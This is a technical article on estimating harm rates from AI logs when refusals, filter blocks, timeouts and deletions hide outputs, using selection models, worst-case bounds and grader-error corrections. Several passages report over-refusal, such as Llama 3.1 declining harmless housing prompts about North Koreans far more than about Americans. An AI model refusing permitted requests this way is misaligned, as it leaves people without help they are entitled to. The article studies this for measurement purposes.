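# Estimating AI harm rates from logs when refusals and non-responses hide outputs

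## Why answered requests misstate the harm rate

Companies that run AI systems usually keep logs of users' requests and the systems' answers. A harm rate is the share of a stated set of requests whose output is, or would be, harmful under a fixed grading rule, such as whether it contains working instructions for a crime. Analysts usually estimate this rate by grading the answers in the log and calculating the share that are harmful. But some requests have no answer to grade. The model declined some, a filter blocked others, some calls timed out, and the operator may have deleted other answers later. These missing answers are *hidden outputs*, and the answers still in the log are *visible outputs*. To estimate the harm rate for all requests, an analyst has to account for the hidden outputs without being able to read them.

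Statisticians call this a sample selection problem. Their selection models estimate a rate for the whole population from its visible part and a model of what made that part visible. These estimates mainly assume that the unrecorded causes of refusal and harm follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and are independent of the features the analyst puts into the model. Both assumptions are less plausible when refusal and harm both depend on prompt difficulty, meaning whatever in a prompt makes refusal and a harmful answer more or less likely.

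Hidden outputs distort the harm rate because they are rarely a random sample of the traffic. Refusals are meant to stop the worst answers. In a biosecurity screening test in *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 71 of 100 sequences standing in for toxins, against 18 of 100 benign ones. The model's published detection and false-alarm rates exclude the refused sequences, so they describe only the half or so of the test that it agreed to screen.

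Models can also refuse many harmless requests. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about everyday dealings, such as renting a room, with people described by nationality and mental health. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. The gap comes from one small model and synthetic prompts, so its size probably doesn't generalize. Still, the direction of the error can't be assumed, because a system that refuses many harmless requests could have hidden outputs that are safer than its visible ones.

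### The term the log lacks

Let S = 1 if a request's output is visible and S = 0 if it is hidden. Let Y = 1 if the output is harmful, or would have been had the system answered, and Y = 0 otherwise. The overall harm rate then splits into two parts:

$$P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 \mid S=1)\,P(S=1) + P(Y=1 \mid S=0)\,P(S=0)$$

If the log records every request, counting gives P(S=1) and P(S=0), the shares of requests with visible and hidden outputs. Grading the visible outputs gives P(Y=1 | S=1). The log contains no information about P(Y=1 | S=0), the harm rate among hidden outputs.

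Take a log of 100,000 requests, which will serve as the running example. It has 20,000 hidden outputs and 80,000 visible ones, and graders find 2,080 of the visible outputs harmful. The visible rate is 2,080 / 80,000, or 2.6%. The overall rate depends on a number that has to come from somewhere else:

| Harm rate among hidden outputs | Harmful hidden outputs | Harmful outputs in all | Overall harm rate |
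|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 520 | 2,600 | 2.60% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 4,080 | 4.08% |
| 20% | 4,000 | 6,080 | 6.08% |

In the bottom row the true rate is more than twice the visible one, though not a single visible record has changed. The error has a simple form:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=1) - P(Y=1) = P(S=0)\,\big[P(Y=1 \mid S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid S=0)\big]$$

The error in the visible rate is proportional to both the share of outputs that are hidden and the difference in harm rate between hidden and visible outputs. If either is zero, the visible rate is correct. In the example, each additional percentage point of harm among the hidden outputs raises the overall rate by a fifth of a point.

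A bigger log doesn't remove this bias. With 80,000 graded outputs, the ordinary 95% confidence interval around 2.6% runs from about 2.5% to 2.7%, which excludes both 4.08% and 6.08%. The interval accounts only for chance variation among visible outputs. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, make the same point about error rates. As the sample grows without limit, the rate among labelled cases approaches the true rate for labelled cases, which generally differs from the rate for all cases.

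The example's figures are round numbers for illustration, and ordinary traffic has much lower rates of blocking and harm. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) reports a replay of 150,454 production inputs in which the filters blocked between 0.11% and 0.15% of the traffic, while the harmful-response rate was about 0.08%. An automatic grader supplied the harm labels because privacy rules kept people from reading the content, and by its labels most of the blocks were false alarms. Still, the block rate was higher than the harmful-response rate, so the blocked outputs could affect the harm estimate even in ordinary traffic. Tests built from risky prompts have far more hidden outputs, about half in the BioFirewall case.

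### Three ways for outputs to go missing

How an analyst can handle the missing term depends on why the outputs are missing. The standard vocabulary comes from the statistician Donald Rubin's 1976 work on missing data.

Outputs are *missing completely at random* when the hidden ones are a uniformly random subset of all outputs. An overloaded server that drops one request in five regardless of content would hide outputs this way, but refusals essentially never do. When outputs are missing completely at random, the hidden and visible ones have the same harm rate apart from chance, so 2.6% is a fair estimate for the whole log.

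*Missing at random* is a weaker assumption. Hidden and visible outputs may have different harm rates overall, but they have the same rate among requests with the same recorded features. Suppose the log tags 1,000 requests as computer security, and the system answered 600 of them, 54 harmfully (9%), and refused 400. The system may be stricter on security than on cooking, but if its refusals within the security tag are unrelated to how harmful the answers would have been, the 9% rate also applies to the refused requests. That makes 36 more harmful outputs, and the analyst can repeat the calculation for each tag.

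Outputs are *missing not at random* when hidden and visible outputs differ in harm rate even among requests with the same recorded features. For example, the model may refuse requests whose phrasing suggests a real target, a detail the "security" tag doesn't capture. The 400 refused requests might then have produced harmful answers 20% of the time, giving 80 harmful outputs instead of the 36 estimated by the tag-by-tag method. The harm rate for the whole tag would be 13.4% instead of 9%.

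The log is identical in these last two cases, with 600 answers, 54 of them harmful, and 400 blanks. Econometricians say that the overall rate is not *identified*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind, together with the stated assumptions, would not fix it to a single value. The visible rate is identified without any assumption about why outputs are missing, but identifying the overall rate requires an assumption, such as "missing at random" or a suitable selection model, to supply information that the data lack. With no assumption about the hidden outputs, the data still confine the overall rate to a range between worst-case bounds.

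The closest AI precedent is *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023), which studies programs that label inputs, such as images, and may decline to label the ones they are unsure of. The paper aims to estimate the score a program would have earned had it been unable to decline. Like a harm rate that includes refusals, this score depends on what would have happened if the system had answered. The paper treats each abstention as a missing prediction and shows that the score can be identified from the data if predictions are missing at random given the input and every input has some chance of getting an answer. If a program always declines certain inputs, its performance on them could be arbitrarily bad and no amount of data would reveal it.

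For classifiers that abstain, the first condition holds almost automatically: the decision to abstain can't depend on the true label once the input is fixed, because the classifier never sees that label for a new test case. AI refusals can violate this condition because harm is a property of the output, and many systems run a filter that reads the draft answer before deciding whether to release it. If such a system gets the same prompt twice, the filter may block the worse draft, so hidden outputs are more harmful than visible ones even when the prompt is identical. Where the decision does depend on the prompt alone, the analyst typically adjusts for a topic tag, a language and perhaps a moderation score, which is far less information than the model had. The second condition, that every prompt has some chance of being answered, is also doubtful, since a well-trained model refuses some prompts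 every time.

### Wages, loans and bail

Economists ran into this problem in wage data. A survey records wages only for people who have jobs, and people decide whether to work partly based on what they could earn, so the wages of working women are a poor guide to what women outside the workforce would be paid. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977) treats the missing wages as an omitted-variable problem. Among cases with recorded outcomes, the unrecorded causes of the outcome no longer average zero, and their average varies with the chance that the outcome is recorded. Heckman's two-step method estimates this average and adds it to the regression as another variable. The method assumes that the unrecorded causes of the outcome and of whether it is recorded are jointly normal.

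Heckman points out in "Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error" (1979) that selection can come from the people under study or from the analyst, who may throw out incomplete records. In AI logs, a model's refusal is the first kind of selection, and an audit script that deletes refusals before scoring is the second. Both distort the estimated harm rate in the same way. Selection can also make an irrelevant variable look important. Having children affects whether a woman works, so among working women children can appear to lower wages even if they have no effect on what an employer would pay. Similarly, a prompt feature that only triggers refusals can appear to predict harm among answered requests.

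Heckman also distinguishes censored samples, where the analyst can estimate each case's chance of being visible, from truncated samples, where the data do not allow that estimate. A log that keeps refused prompts and lacks only the answers is censored. If blocked requests leave no trace, the log is truncated, and even P(S=0) is unknown. Published rates can also leave out blocked requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) computes how often models decline harmful prompts after excluding requests that the provider's interface blocked before the model produced anything. It lists the number of these blocks for each model, so readers can add them back.

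Selection doesn't always bias estimates much. In Heckman's data on American women aged 30 to 44, it affected estimates of how much women worked but had little effect on estimates of their hourly wage.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named the same difficulty in computer science. Its main case is bail, where we can observe whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge released them. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to test an algorithm against its human loan officers. When the algorithm rejected someone the officers had approved, repayment records showed whether it was right. When it approved someone they had rejected, there was no loan to check. An operator thinking of changing a refusal threshold has the same problem. They can check the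 logged outputs that a stricter filter would have blocked, but they have no outputs for the refused requests that a looser filter would have answered.

Later work draws on both traditions. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, trace selective labels to the econometrics of the 1970s and 1980s. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) uses a two-step Heckman model as one of its benchmarks for credit scoring.

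### What exists for AI refusals

Searches of the preprint literature on 4 December 2026 found no study that applies a Heckman-type correction to refusals in AI logs. Two papers come closest. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts model responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers, then measures how often models refuse benign prompts and how often they answer toxic ones unsafely. Neither rate measures what refused requests would have produced. *RAW* (2026) adjusts for selection in logs of deployed chatbots, but the outcome it studies is whether a user continues after a refusal, and it assumes that recorded features capture everything relevant. The paper calls this "an assumption, not a test" and says that a strong enough unrecorded cause could reverse the sign of a result.

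*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies Heckman's method to a different problem in machine learning. It builds the method into neural networks and tests it on simulated data, where the true values are known. With an instrument, a variable that affects visibility and has no other link to the outcome, the average error was 0.002 in regions where selection had thinned the data. Without one, it was 0.582 for the better of two versions. The estimated correlation between the unrecorded causes of visibility and outcome was 0.14, far below the true value of 0.9. An analyst working with a real log would have no true value to check the estimate against.

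Evidence on how these estimators behave therefore has to come mostly from other settings where a person or an institution decides which outcomes are observed, such as lending and HIV surveys in which some people decline the blood test. In these settings, whoever makes the decision knows something the analyst doesn't. AI logs usually give the analyst more information, because they hold the full text of a refused prompt, which is far more than a survey records about someone who refused to take part. But the model that refuses is also the model that would have written the harmful answer, so the causes of refusal and harm may be more closely related than they are in lending, where the loan officer makes the decision and the borrower repays or defaults.

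## Choosing the harm rate and sorting the missing records

An analyst can compute several different harm rates for the same log, and some of them need no information about the hidden outputs. It therefore pays to choose the rate before choosing a correction. Four rates cover most of the decisions an operator faces:

| Rate | Definition | In the example log | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
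| Delivered rate | Harmful outputs that reach users, as a share of all requests | 2,080 / 100,000 = 2.08% | Whether the system, refusals included, does an acceptable amount of harm |
| Answered rate | Harmful outputs as a share of visible outputs | 2,080 / 80,000 = 2.6% | How far to trust an answer the system gives |
| No-refusal rate | Share of all requests whose output would be harmful if the system refused none | Unknown; 4.08% if 10% of hidden outputs would be harmful | Whether the operator can do without a filter |
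| Withheld rate | Harmful outputs as a share of those the system generated and then withheld | Unknown | Whether an output filter blocks mostly harmful answers |

The delivered rate equals the answered rate times the share of requests answered (2.6% × 0.8 = 2.08%). It counts every refusal as a harmless output. If refusals deliver nothing harmful, the analyst knows how all 100,000 requests turned out, and there is no selection problem to correct. This rate is nearly sufficient for an operator who only wants to know how much harm the deployed system delivers, but some hidden outputs did reach users before they were lost from the log.

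A system can lower its delivered rate just by refusing more requests. If the example system refused a random half of the requests it now answers, its delivered rate would fall to 1.04%, but its remaining answers would be as harmful as before. The answered rate can rise even when users receive exactly the same harmful answers. For example, if the system started refusing 20,000 harmless requests that it now answers, its answered rate would rise to 2,080 / 60,000, or 3.47%.

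The same problem arises in tests of factual accuracy, where a model may abstain from questions it would probably get wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that any single score over all questions must assign abstentions a value. Overall accuracy counts them as wrong answers, while the hallucination rate (wrong answers over all questions) counts them as right ones. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Their hallucination rates are 0.05% and 8%, but the second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The paper's solution is to report the share of questions answered alongside the error rate among the answers. For the example log, that would be "80% answered,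 2.6% of answers harmful", and multiplying the two gives the delivered rate.

A selection model estimates the no-refusal rate, which is the overall rate P(Y=1) from the previous section. This rate describes a hypothetical case, so the analyst has to specify how the refusals would be removed. Switching off a filter doesn't change the model, but removing the refusals that the model itself writes would require a differently trained model. The two changes could produce different harm rates on the same requests.

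The withheld rate is the share of blocked drafts that were harmful. If the operator kept those drafts, graders can measure the rate directly. If the operator discarded them, the answered rate is a poor substitute, because the filter blocked these drafts for looking harmful. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of withheld answers to factual questions that were wrong. It averaged 59% when the filter relied on the probabilities the model gave its own words, and 85% when it relied on how closely repeated answers agreed in meaning. A model trained to abstain produces no draft to withhold, so they used the answers the model gave before this training.

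### What the log holds when an answer is missing

For each request without a gradable answer, the analyst needs to know what the log still holds and whether any text reached the user. Together these settle which rates the gap affects:

| Record | What the log holds | What reached the user | Rates affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal written by the model | The refusal, as ordinary text | The refusal | No-refusal; also answered, if the analyst mistakes it for an answer |
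| Classifier stop before output | Prompt, refusal code, sometimes a category | Nothing | No-refusal |
| Classifier stop during output | The same, and perhaps the partial text | The partial text, if the answer was streaming | No-refusal; delivered if the text got out, withheld if it didn't |
| Validation error | An error code and message | Nothing | None if the request was malformed; no-refusal if the check concerned content |
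| Timeout or overload | An error code, perhaps partial text | Nothing, or the partial text | No-refusal; delivered if text got out |
| Retention opt-out or deletion | At most a record that the request took place | The whole answer | Delivered, answered and no-refusal |
| Grader failed or declined | The whole answer, with no harm label | The whole answer | Delivered, answered and no-refusal |

How a refusal appears in the logs depends on the provider. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal in its API, the interface through which other programs send requests to its Claude models. A safety classifier, a separate program that checks the exchange, can stop the response, and the API then returns the stop reason "refusal". Input and copyright checks can reject a request with error code 400. The model can also write a refusal itself, which the API returns as ordinary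 text. A script that looks for only one of these formats misses the other two.

Classifier refusals are easy to overlook because they arrive with HTTP status 200, the code for success, so a dashboard that tracks only errors won't show them. In a batch job, where a customer submits many requests together, the API marks a refused item as "succeeded". An analyst who treats every success as an answer will count these refusals as visible outputs. Suppose a script does this with 12,000 of the example's 20,000 hidden outputs, and the grader marks them all harmless. The answered rate drops from 2.6% to 2,080 / 92,000, or 2.26%. The delivered rate stays the same because it already counts refusals as harmless.

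A classifier can stop a response before the model produces any output or partway through an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives an example of an early stop, with empty content and zero output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). After a later stop, the response may contain partial text, which Anthropic tells developers to discard as incomplete. This is sensible when building an application, but it can remove harmful text that users saw from the log. If the answer was streaming, or appearing piece by piece, the user has already read the text that the developer deletes. Suppose 500 of the example's hidden outputs stopped midway and a fifth of them had already delivered something harmful. That adds 100 harmful outputs and brings the delivered rate to 2.18%.

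Without streaming, the partial text may never leave the provider. When a second model takes over a request after a midway stop, a non-streaming response omits the stopped model's text but still reports how many tokens it produced. This text belongs in the withheld rate, and for an outside analyst the token count is all that remains of it. (The second model's answer belongs in that model's own harm rate.)

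Classifier refusals usually carry a category as well, and only some categories, such as "cyber" and "bio", are about harm. The "frontier_llm" category covers help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts under its commercial terms, and "reasoning_extraction" covers prompts that ask the model to write out its internal reasoning. Answers to many of these requests would be harmless under a grading rule about something like instructions for crimes. An analyst who assumed that every refused request was as risky as the cyber ones would overstate the no-refusal rate.

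Under its billing rules as of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a refusal before any output only in the bio, frontier_llm and reasoning_extraction categories, where it measures low volumes of false positives. This also suggests that the cyber category catches more legitimate work, though Anthropic doesn't give the figures there.

One risky prompt can also hide several outputs. After a refusal, Anthropic's API keeps refusing until the developer removes or rephrases the turn that triggered it, or clears the conversation, so even a harmless follow-up question can go unanswered. The example's 20,000 hidden outputs might therefore come from far fewer separate decisions, in which case a confidence interval that treats each request as independent would be too narrow.

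An analyst can't identify refusals by error code alone. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists malformed requests, unsupported settings and some spending limits that customers set for themselves under code 400. A malformed request would have had no answer under any refusal policy, so the analyst should drop it from the denominator. A copyright rejection uses the same code but is a refusal, so the analyst has to read the error message to tell the two apart. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, rejects requests above the size limit before they reach Anthropic's servers. A server log therefore has no record of them, which makes it truncated in Heckman's sense.

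Timeouts, rate limits and overloads come closest to hiding outputs completely at random, but they may not do so. Long requests are more likely to time out, and a full set of instructions takes longer to write than a one-line reply. If harmful answers are longer than harmless ones, timeouts hide a larger share of them. A streaming response can also fail after it has started, so the user receives part of an answer even though the status code is 200.

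Retries can also inflate the count. Anthropic's software for developers automatically resends a request up to twice by default after a temporary failure, so one request can leave three records. The analyst should merge these records and keep the final outcome. The example's total of 100,000 requests excludes malformed calls and includes each retried request once.

Some answers are missing or incomplete without a refusal or an error. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for answers that reach a length limit set by the developer and answers that fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. Graders can score the part that exists, which is enough to calculate the delivered rate, but they can't know whether the answer would have become harmful later on. Occasionally the model returns an empty response with the code for a normal ending,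 most often after using a tool such as a calculator. An empty response counts as harmless in the delivered rate, and because the system didn't refuse, an analyst can reasonably count it as harmless in the no-refusal rate too.

Deleted answers pose a different problem from refusals because the user received those answers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for keeping API inputs and outputs. Anthropic keeps less under agreements with some customers, and may keep other records longer to enforce its usage policy. Anthropic's *API and data retention* requires 30-day retention for a set of "Covered Models". A further policy change, which Anthropic dated to 9 June 2026, applies only to customers with zero-retention arrangements. The records left in a log can therefore vary with the customer, the model and the date.

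These rules can bias a harm rate in either direction. Customers who opt out of retention may handle medical records or security work, and their traffic probably differs from everyone else's. Keeping records for enforcement has the opposite effect to a refusal, because it preserves suspicious records. Suppose that after 30 days the operator of the example system has deleted everything except 5,000 answers under investigation, 1,500 of them harmful. The visible harm rate would then be 30%.

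Safety refusals are probably not missing completely at random, because they depend on what the request says, unlike rate limits, which depend on how many requests a customer sends. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) estimates models' abilities from benchmark results and tests its method on simulated data with gaps. It groups refusals with slow connections and rate limits as missing completely at random, on the grounds that all of these are external failures.

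Experiments that change only the demographic group named in a prompt show that refused outputs aren't missing completely at random, because the refusal rate changes with the group. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) gave three models from 2024 the same malicious prompts about 41 demographic groups. Refusal rates differed between groups on nearly every attribute and model they tested, with prompts about Mexicans among the most refused and prompts about Americans and Canadians among the least.

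Qu and colleagues also give benchmark questions that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of data missing *not* at random, and they simulate this by hiding only the wrong answers on some questions. The same appendix therefore puts safety refusals in both classes. This inconsistency probably matters little in their main application, because maths questions seldom provoke a refusal. But an analyst who put the refusals in a harm log in the other class would see no need to correct for them at all.

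### Refusals written as ordinary text

When the model writes its own refusal, there is no code to look for, so the analyst has to recognise it from the wording. The study by Kashif and colleagues shows how unreliable this can be. It collected 720 responses from three models, half to prompts about how the model would feel in a social situation and half to prompts about what action to take, such as whether to help someone with housing. Its filter marked a response as a refusal if it contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or had fewer than 50 characters. The filter removed 158 responses, and Kashif and colleagues confirmed 154 of them as refusals, all from Llama 3.1.

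On the action prompts, Llama refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The original filter missed twenty of the North Korean refusals because they spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe and it recognised only the straight one. Counting those twenty as answers lowers the North Korean refusals to 38 and the ratio to 1.15.

Phrase matching can also remove real answers. Of the 67 responses that the filter removed from the social prompts, four were real answers with a refusal phrase in the middle, and all four concerned North Koreans. Every checked match at the start of a response was a true refusal. The phrase's position therefore helps distinguish refusals from real answers, and checking the mid-response matches by hand takes little work.

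Some responses object to a request and then fulfil it. Khorramrouz and Levy call these partial refusals and keep them separate from both refusal and compliance. Asked for an essay on why Canadians shouldn't hold significant roles in technology firms, one model said it didn't want to spread stereotypes, then argued the case. A grader should treat such a response as a visible output. Khorramrouz and Levy sorted responses with a keyword filter followed by a language model. Against human annotators on 500 samples, this method achieved an F1 score of about 92.5%, where F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and 100% is perfect. That is good agreement, but small errors matter when harm is rare. If 200 harmful partial refusals were wrongly counted among the example's 20,000 hidden outputs, the true delivered rate would be 2.28%.

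Grading everything, refusals included, is not a reliable way to avoid the sorting. Kashif and colleagues tried it with seven instruments for detecting bias: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. None identified the unequal refusals as such. One word list flagged all 154 refusals, but only because its entries include "can" and the software had split "can't" in two. The toxicity classifier flagged none. Two judges flagged between 69% and 99% of the refusals, but they also flagged almost everything else. The other two judges were more discriminating and flagged few or none, so adding the refusals made the group that Llama refused more often look less badly treated. On the social prompts, one judge's ratio of flagged responses about North Koreans to those about Americans fell from 4.96 to 3.78.

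The paper therefore recommends reporting the refusal rate for each group and the bias among completed answers, and counting responses that disclaim and then answer as a separate category. The equivalent for harm is to report, for each kind of request, the refusal rate and the harm rate among answers.

The paper also argues that refusing can itself be a harm, because some people get worse service than others for the same request. One judge's labels partly reflected this harm. It flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, ten of them because of the refusal itself. But grading one response at a time can't show whether one group is refused more often than another. The study also doesn't establish how common this harm is, since sanctions on North Korea might explain some of the refusals.

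If the grading rule counts unjustified refusals as harmful, the log alone no longer gives the delivered rate. Suppose 600 of the example's refusals wrongly denied someone harmless help. The delivered rate would rise from 2.08% to 2.68%. Those refusals are in the log, so no selection model is necessary, but someone has to judge each request and compare refusals across groups. A stricter filter usually reduces harmful answers and increases unjustified refusals, and a combined rate could hide this trade-off by staying flat while both parts changed a great deal.

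### Answers the grader skips or gets wrong

A visible answer is useful only if the grader labels it correctly. Many graders are language models, and they sometimes return nothing usable. In the study by Kashif and colleagues, the smallest judge gave an unreadable verdict on two of the 154 refusals, and the researchers counted both as unflagged. This made no difference there, but the same default is risky in a harm log because a grader model may refuse to read the answers that matter most. In the *BioFirewall* test, for example, the screening model refused toxin stand-ins far more often than benign sequences.

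Suppose the grader in the example declined to score 800 of the 80,000 visible outputs, or 1%, and the analyst recorded them all as harmless. The answered rate is then 2.6%. If all 800 were harmful, it would be 2,880 / 80,000, or 3.6%. The unscored 1% therefore creates a percentage point of uncertainty, far more than the sampling error. Dropping the 800 gives 2.63%, but this assumes that the skipped answers resemble the scored ones. These texts are still in the log, so people can usually read a sample of them.

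Wrong labels do more damage when harm is rare. Let *q* be the share of answers the grader flags, *p* the share that are truly harmful, *c* the share of harmful answers it catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers it flags by mistake. The flags come from both groups:

$$q = c\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Solving for *p* gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use for imperfect medical tests:

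$$p = \frac{q-f}{c-f}$$

If the 2,080 harmful labels in the example came from a grader that catches every harmful answer and has a 1% false-alarm rate, then *p* = (0.026 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or 1.62%. About 1,293 of the flagged answers are harmful and 787 are false alarms. More than a third of the flags are wrong despite the low false-alarm rate, because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones. The delivered rate falls in proportion, from 2.08% to 1.29%. If the grader also misses a tenth of the harmful answers, the corrected answered rate is 1.80%, since the missed cases offset some of the false alarms.

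The corrected harm rate is only as accurate as the estimate of *f*. Suppose the grader flags five of 500 answers that people have found harmless. The estimated false-alarm rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The corrected harm rate is 2.3% at the low end of that interval and 0.3% at the high end. With 50 flags in 5,000 harmless answers, the corrected rate would lie between about 1.3% and 1.9%. Checking a few thousand answers by hand may therefore improve the estimate more than adding another million requests to the log.

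The correction sometimes fails. If *f* is larger than *q*, the estimated harm rate is negative, which suggests that the false-alarm rate in this traffic differs from the one the analyst measured. If the grader flags harmful and harmless answers equally often, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information. The smallest judge in the Kashif study came close to this, flagging every completed answer to the social prompts. Ordinary traffic is also much harder to grade than the example. At a true harm rate of 0.08%, roughly the level in the production replay described earlier, a 1% false-alarm rate would make about 93% of all flags wrong.

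A single value of *f* for the whole log is also too simple. Harmless answers about computer security look more like harmful ones than recipes do, so a grader will probably raise more false alarms on them. Refusals are common on the same topics, so uncorrected labels would make harm appear to rise faster with prompt difficulty than it does. A selection model fitted to those labels would apply the exaggerated trend to the hidden outputs, most of which belong to difficult prompts. To prevent this, the analyst can estimate *c* and *f* separately for each topic, hand-checking extra answers from the topics the system refuses most.

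## Bounds and adjustment for recorded prompt features

To estimate the no-refusal rate, an analyst needs a harm rate for the 20,000 hidden outputs. Two estimates are worth making before fitting any selection model. The first is a range that holds whatever the hidden outputs would have been, and the second is a single figure that is correct if hidden outputs are as harmful as visible ones with the same recorded features. The calculations below treat the example's 2,080 harm labels as correct.

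### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts with missing outcomes and works out what the data can establish with few assumptions or none. For a harm rate the derivation is short. Let *v* be the harm rate among visible outputs, *h* the rate among hidden ones and π the visible share. The overall rate is *v*π + *h*(1 − π). The log gives *v* and π, and since *h* is a proportion it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

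$$v\pi \;\le\; P(Y=1) \;\le\; v\pi + (1-\pi)$$

In the example log, *v*π is 0.026 × 0.8 = 0.0208, so the no-refusal rate lies between 2.08% and 22.08%. It equals the delivered rate, 2.08%, if none of the 20,000 hidden outputs would have been harmful, and 22.08% if all of them would have been. The interval's width is the hidden share, 1 − π, which is 20 percentage points here.

More data won't narrow this range. The chapter *Partial identification and missing data* allows for sampling error by adding the usual 95% margin to the outer end of each bound, which gives 1.99% to 22.17% for the example. A log a hundred times larger with the same proportions would give 2.07% to 22.09%. (Guido Imbens and Manski showed in 2004 that a slightly smaller margin is enough, because the true rate can't be close to both ends of a wide range at once.)

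When few outputs are hidden, the bounds can be narrow enough to be conclusive. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a test of AI housing recommendations, got no usable output from 209 of 6,840 calls. The failure rate varied with the identity details in the prompt, so the paper computed worst-case bounds instead of relying on the usable calls alone. One rate was 39.0% among usable outputs, with bounds of 37.8% and 41.0%. Harm is usually much rarer, so even a small hidden share matters. In the production replay described earlier, filters blocked up to 0.15% of traffic and about 0.08% of responses were harmful, which would give bounds of roughly 0.08% and 0.23%. That range is narrow in absolute terms, but the upper bound is almost three times the lower.

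Such bounds are worth reporting because any more precise estimate between them depends on an assumption. Many analysts nevertheless find them too cautious to be useful. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, object that they allow for kinds of missingness most researchers would consider implausible. In the example, the bounds allow for all 20,000 refused requests producing harmful answers, which nobody thinks would have happened.

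*Inference with imputed data* explains that a fairly weak assumption can narrow the range. A strong enough one reduces it to a point. For refusals, the obvious weak assumption is that hidden outputs are at least as harmful as visible ones. Then *h* is at least 2.6%, which raises the lower bound from 2.08% to 2.6% and leaves the upper bound at 22.08%.

This assumption can hold even when most of a filter's blocks are wrong. If only one block in ten had been right in the production replay, the blocked outputs would still have been over a hundred times as harmful as the average response. The assumption fails when the system refuses many everyday requests, as Llama 3.1 did with prompts about North Koreans. If hidden outputs were *less* harmful than visible ones, the range would be 2.08% to 2.6%, with the visible rate as the upper bound. A log that covers two filter settings can sometimes narrow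 the range further.

### How different the hidden outputs would have to be

Between these extremes, the analyst can assume a specific difference between hidden and visible outputs and calculate the resulting harm rate. Medical statisticians do this for patients who drop out of trials. *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials* uses the informative missingness odds ratio, which is the odds of the event among missing cases divided by the odds among observed ones. The odds of harm are the harm rate divided by one minus that rate. Multiplying the odds always gives a rate below 100%, whereas multiplying the rate itself can exceed that limit, as when 2.6% is multiplied by forty to give 104%.

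The visible odds in the example are 0.026 / 0.974, or 0.0267. If the hidden odds are γ times as high, the hidden rate is 0.0267γ / (1 + 0.0267γ), which leads to these overall rates:

| Odds of harm, hidden relative to visible (γ) | Harm rate among hidden outputs | No-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 6.3% |

No one can tell from the log which row is right, so it is often easier to start from the decision and work backwards. Suppose the operator would remove a filter only if the no-refusal rate were below 5%, which means fewer than 5,000 harmful outputs. The log already shows 2,080, so fewer than 2,920 of the hidden outputs, or 14.6%, could be harmful. The odds of harm at 14.6% are 0.171, which is 6.4 times the odds among visible outputs. The operator then has to judge whether the odds for refused requests would be higher than that.

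Kline and Santos call the equivalent point in their method the breakdown level, which may be easier to judge. They suppose that some share of the missing data could be anything and the rest resembles the observed data. In the example, the overall rate reaches 5% if 12.3% of the hidden outputs are all harmful and the rest have the visible rate of 2.6%. Setting the share that could be anything to zero assumes no difference between missing and observed cases, and setting it to 100% gives Manski's bounds.

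They applied the method to American earnings, which were missing for about a quarter of the people in the census data they used. The finding that schooling paid off more in 1990 than in 1980 held under fairly large departures from missing at random, except among the lowest earners. Small departures could overturn the findings about changes between 1990 and 2000. Because the same missing records can affect some conclusions much more than others, an analyst needs to calculate a breakdown level for each decision.

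### Adjusting for what the log records

The single odds ratio above ignores what the log records about each request. Suppose the example log tags every prompt as ordinary or risky:

| Tag | Requests | Visible | Harmful | Harm rate among visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88,000 | 76,000 | 380 | 0.5% | 12,000 |
| Risky | 12,000 | 4,000 | 1,700 | 42.5% | 8,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 80,000 | 2,080 | 2.6% | 20,000 |

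The system answered 86% of ordinary requests and a third of risky ones. Risky requests account for 12% of the traffic but only 5% of the visible outputs, which is why the visible rate is so low.

*Stratification*, the tag-by-tag method used earlier for security prompts, assumes that outputs are missing at random given the tag. Here it gives 440 harmful outputs (0.5% of 88,000) plus 5,100 (42.5% of 12,000), for a total of 5,540. The no-refusal rate is therefore 5.54%, more than twice the visible rate.

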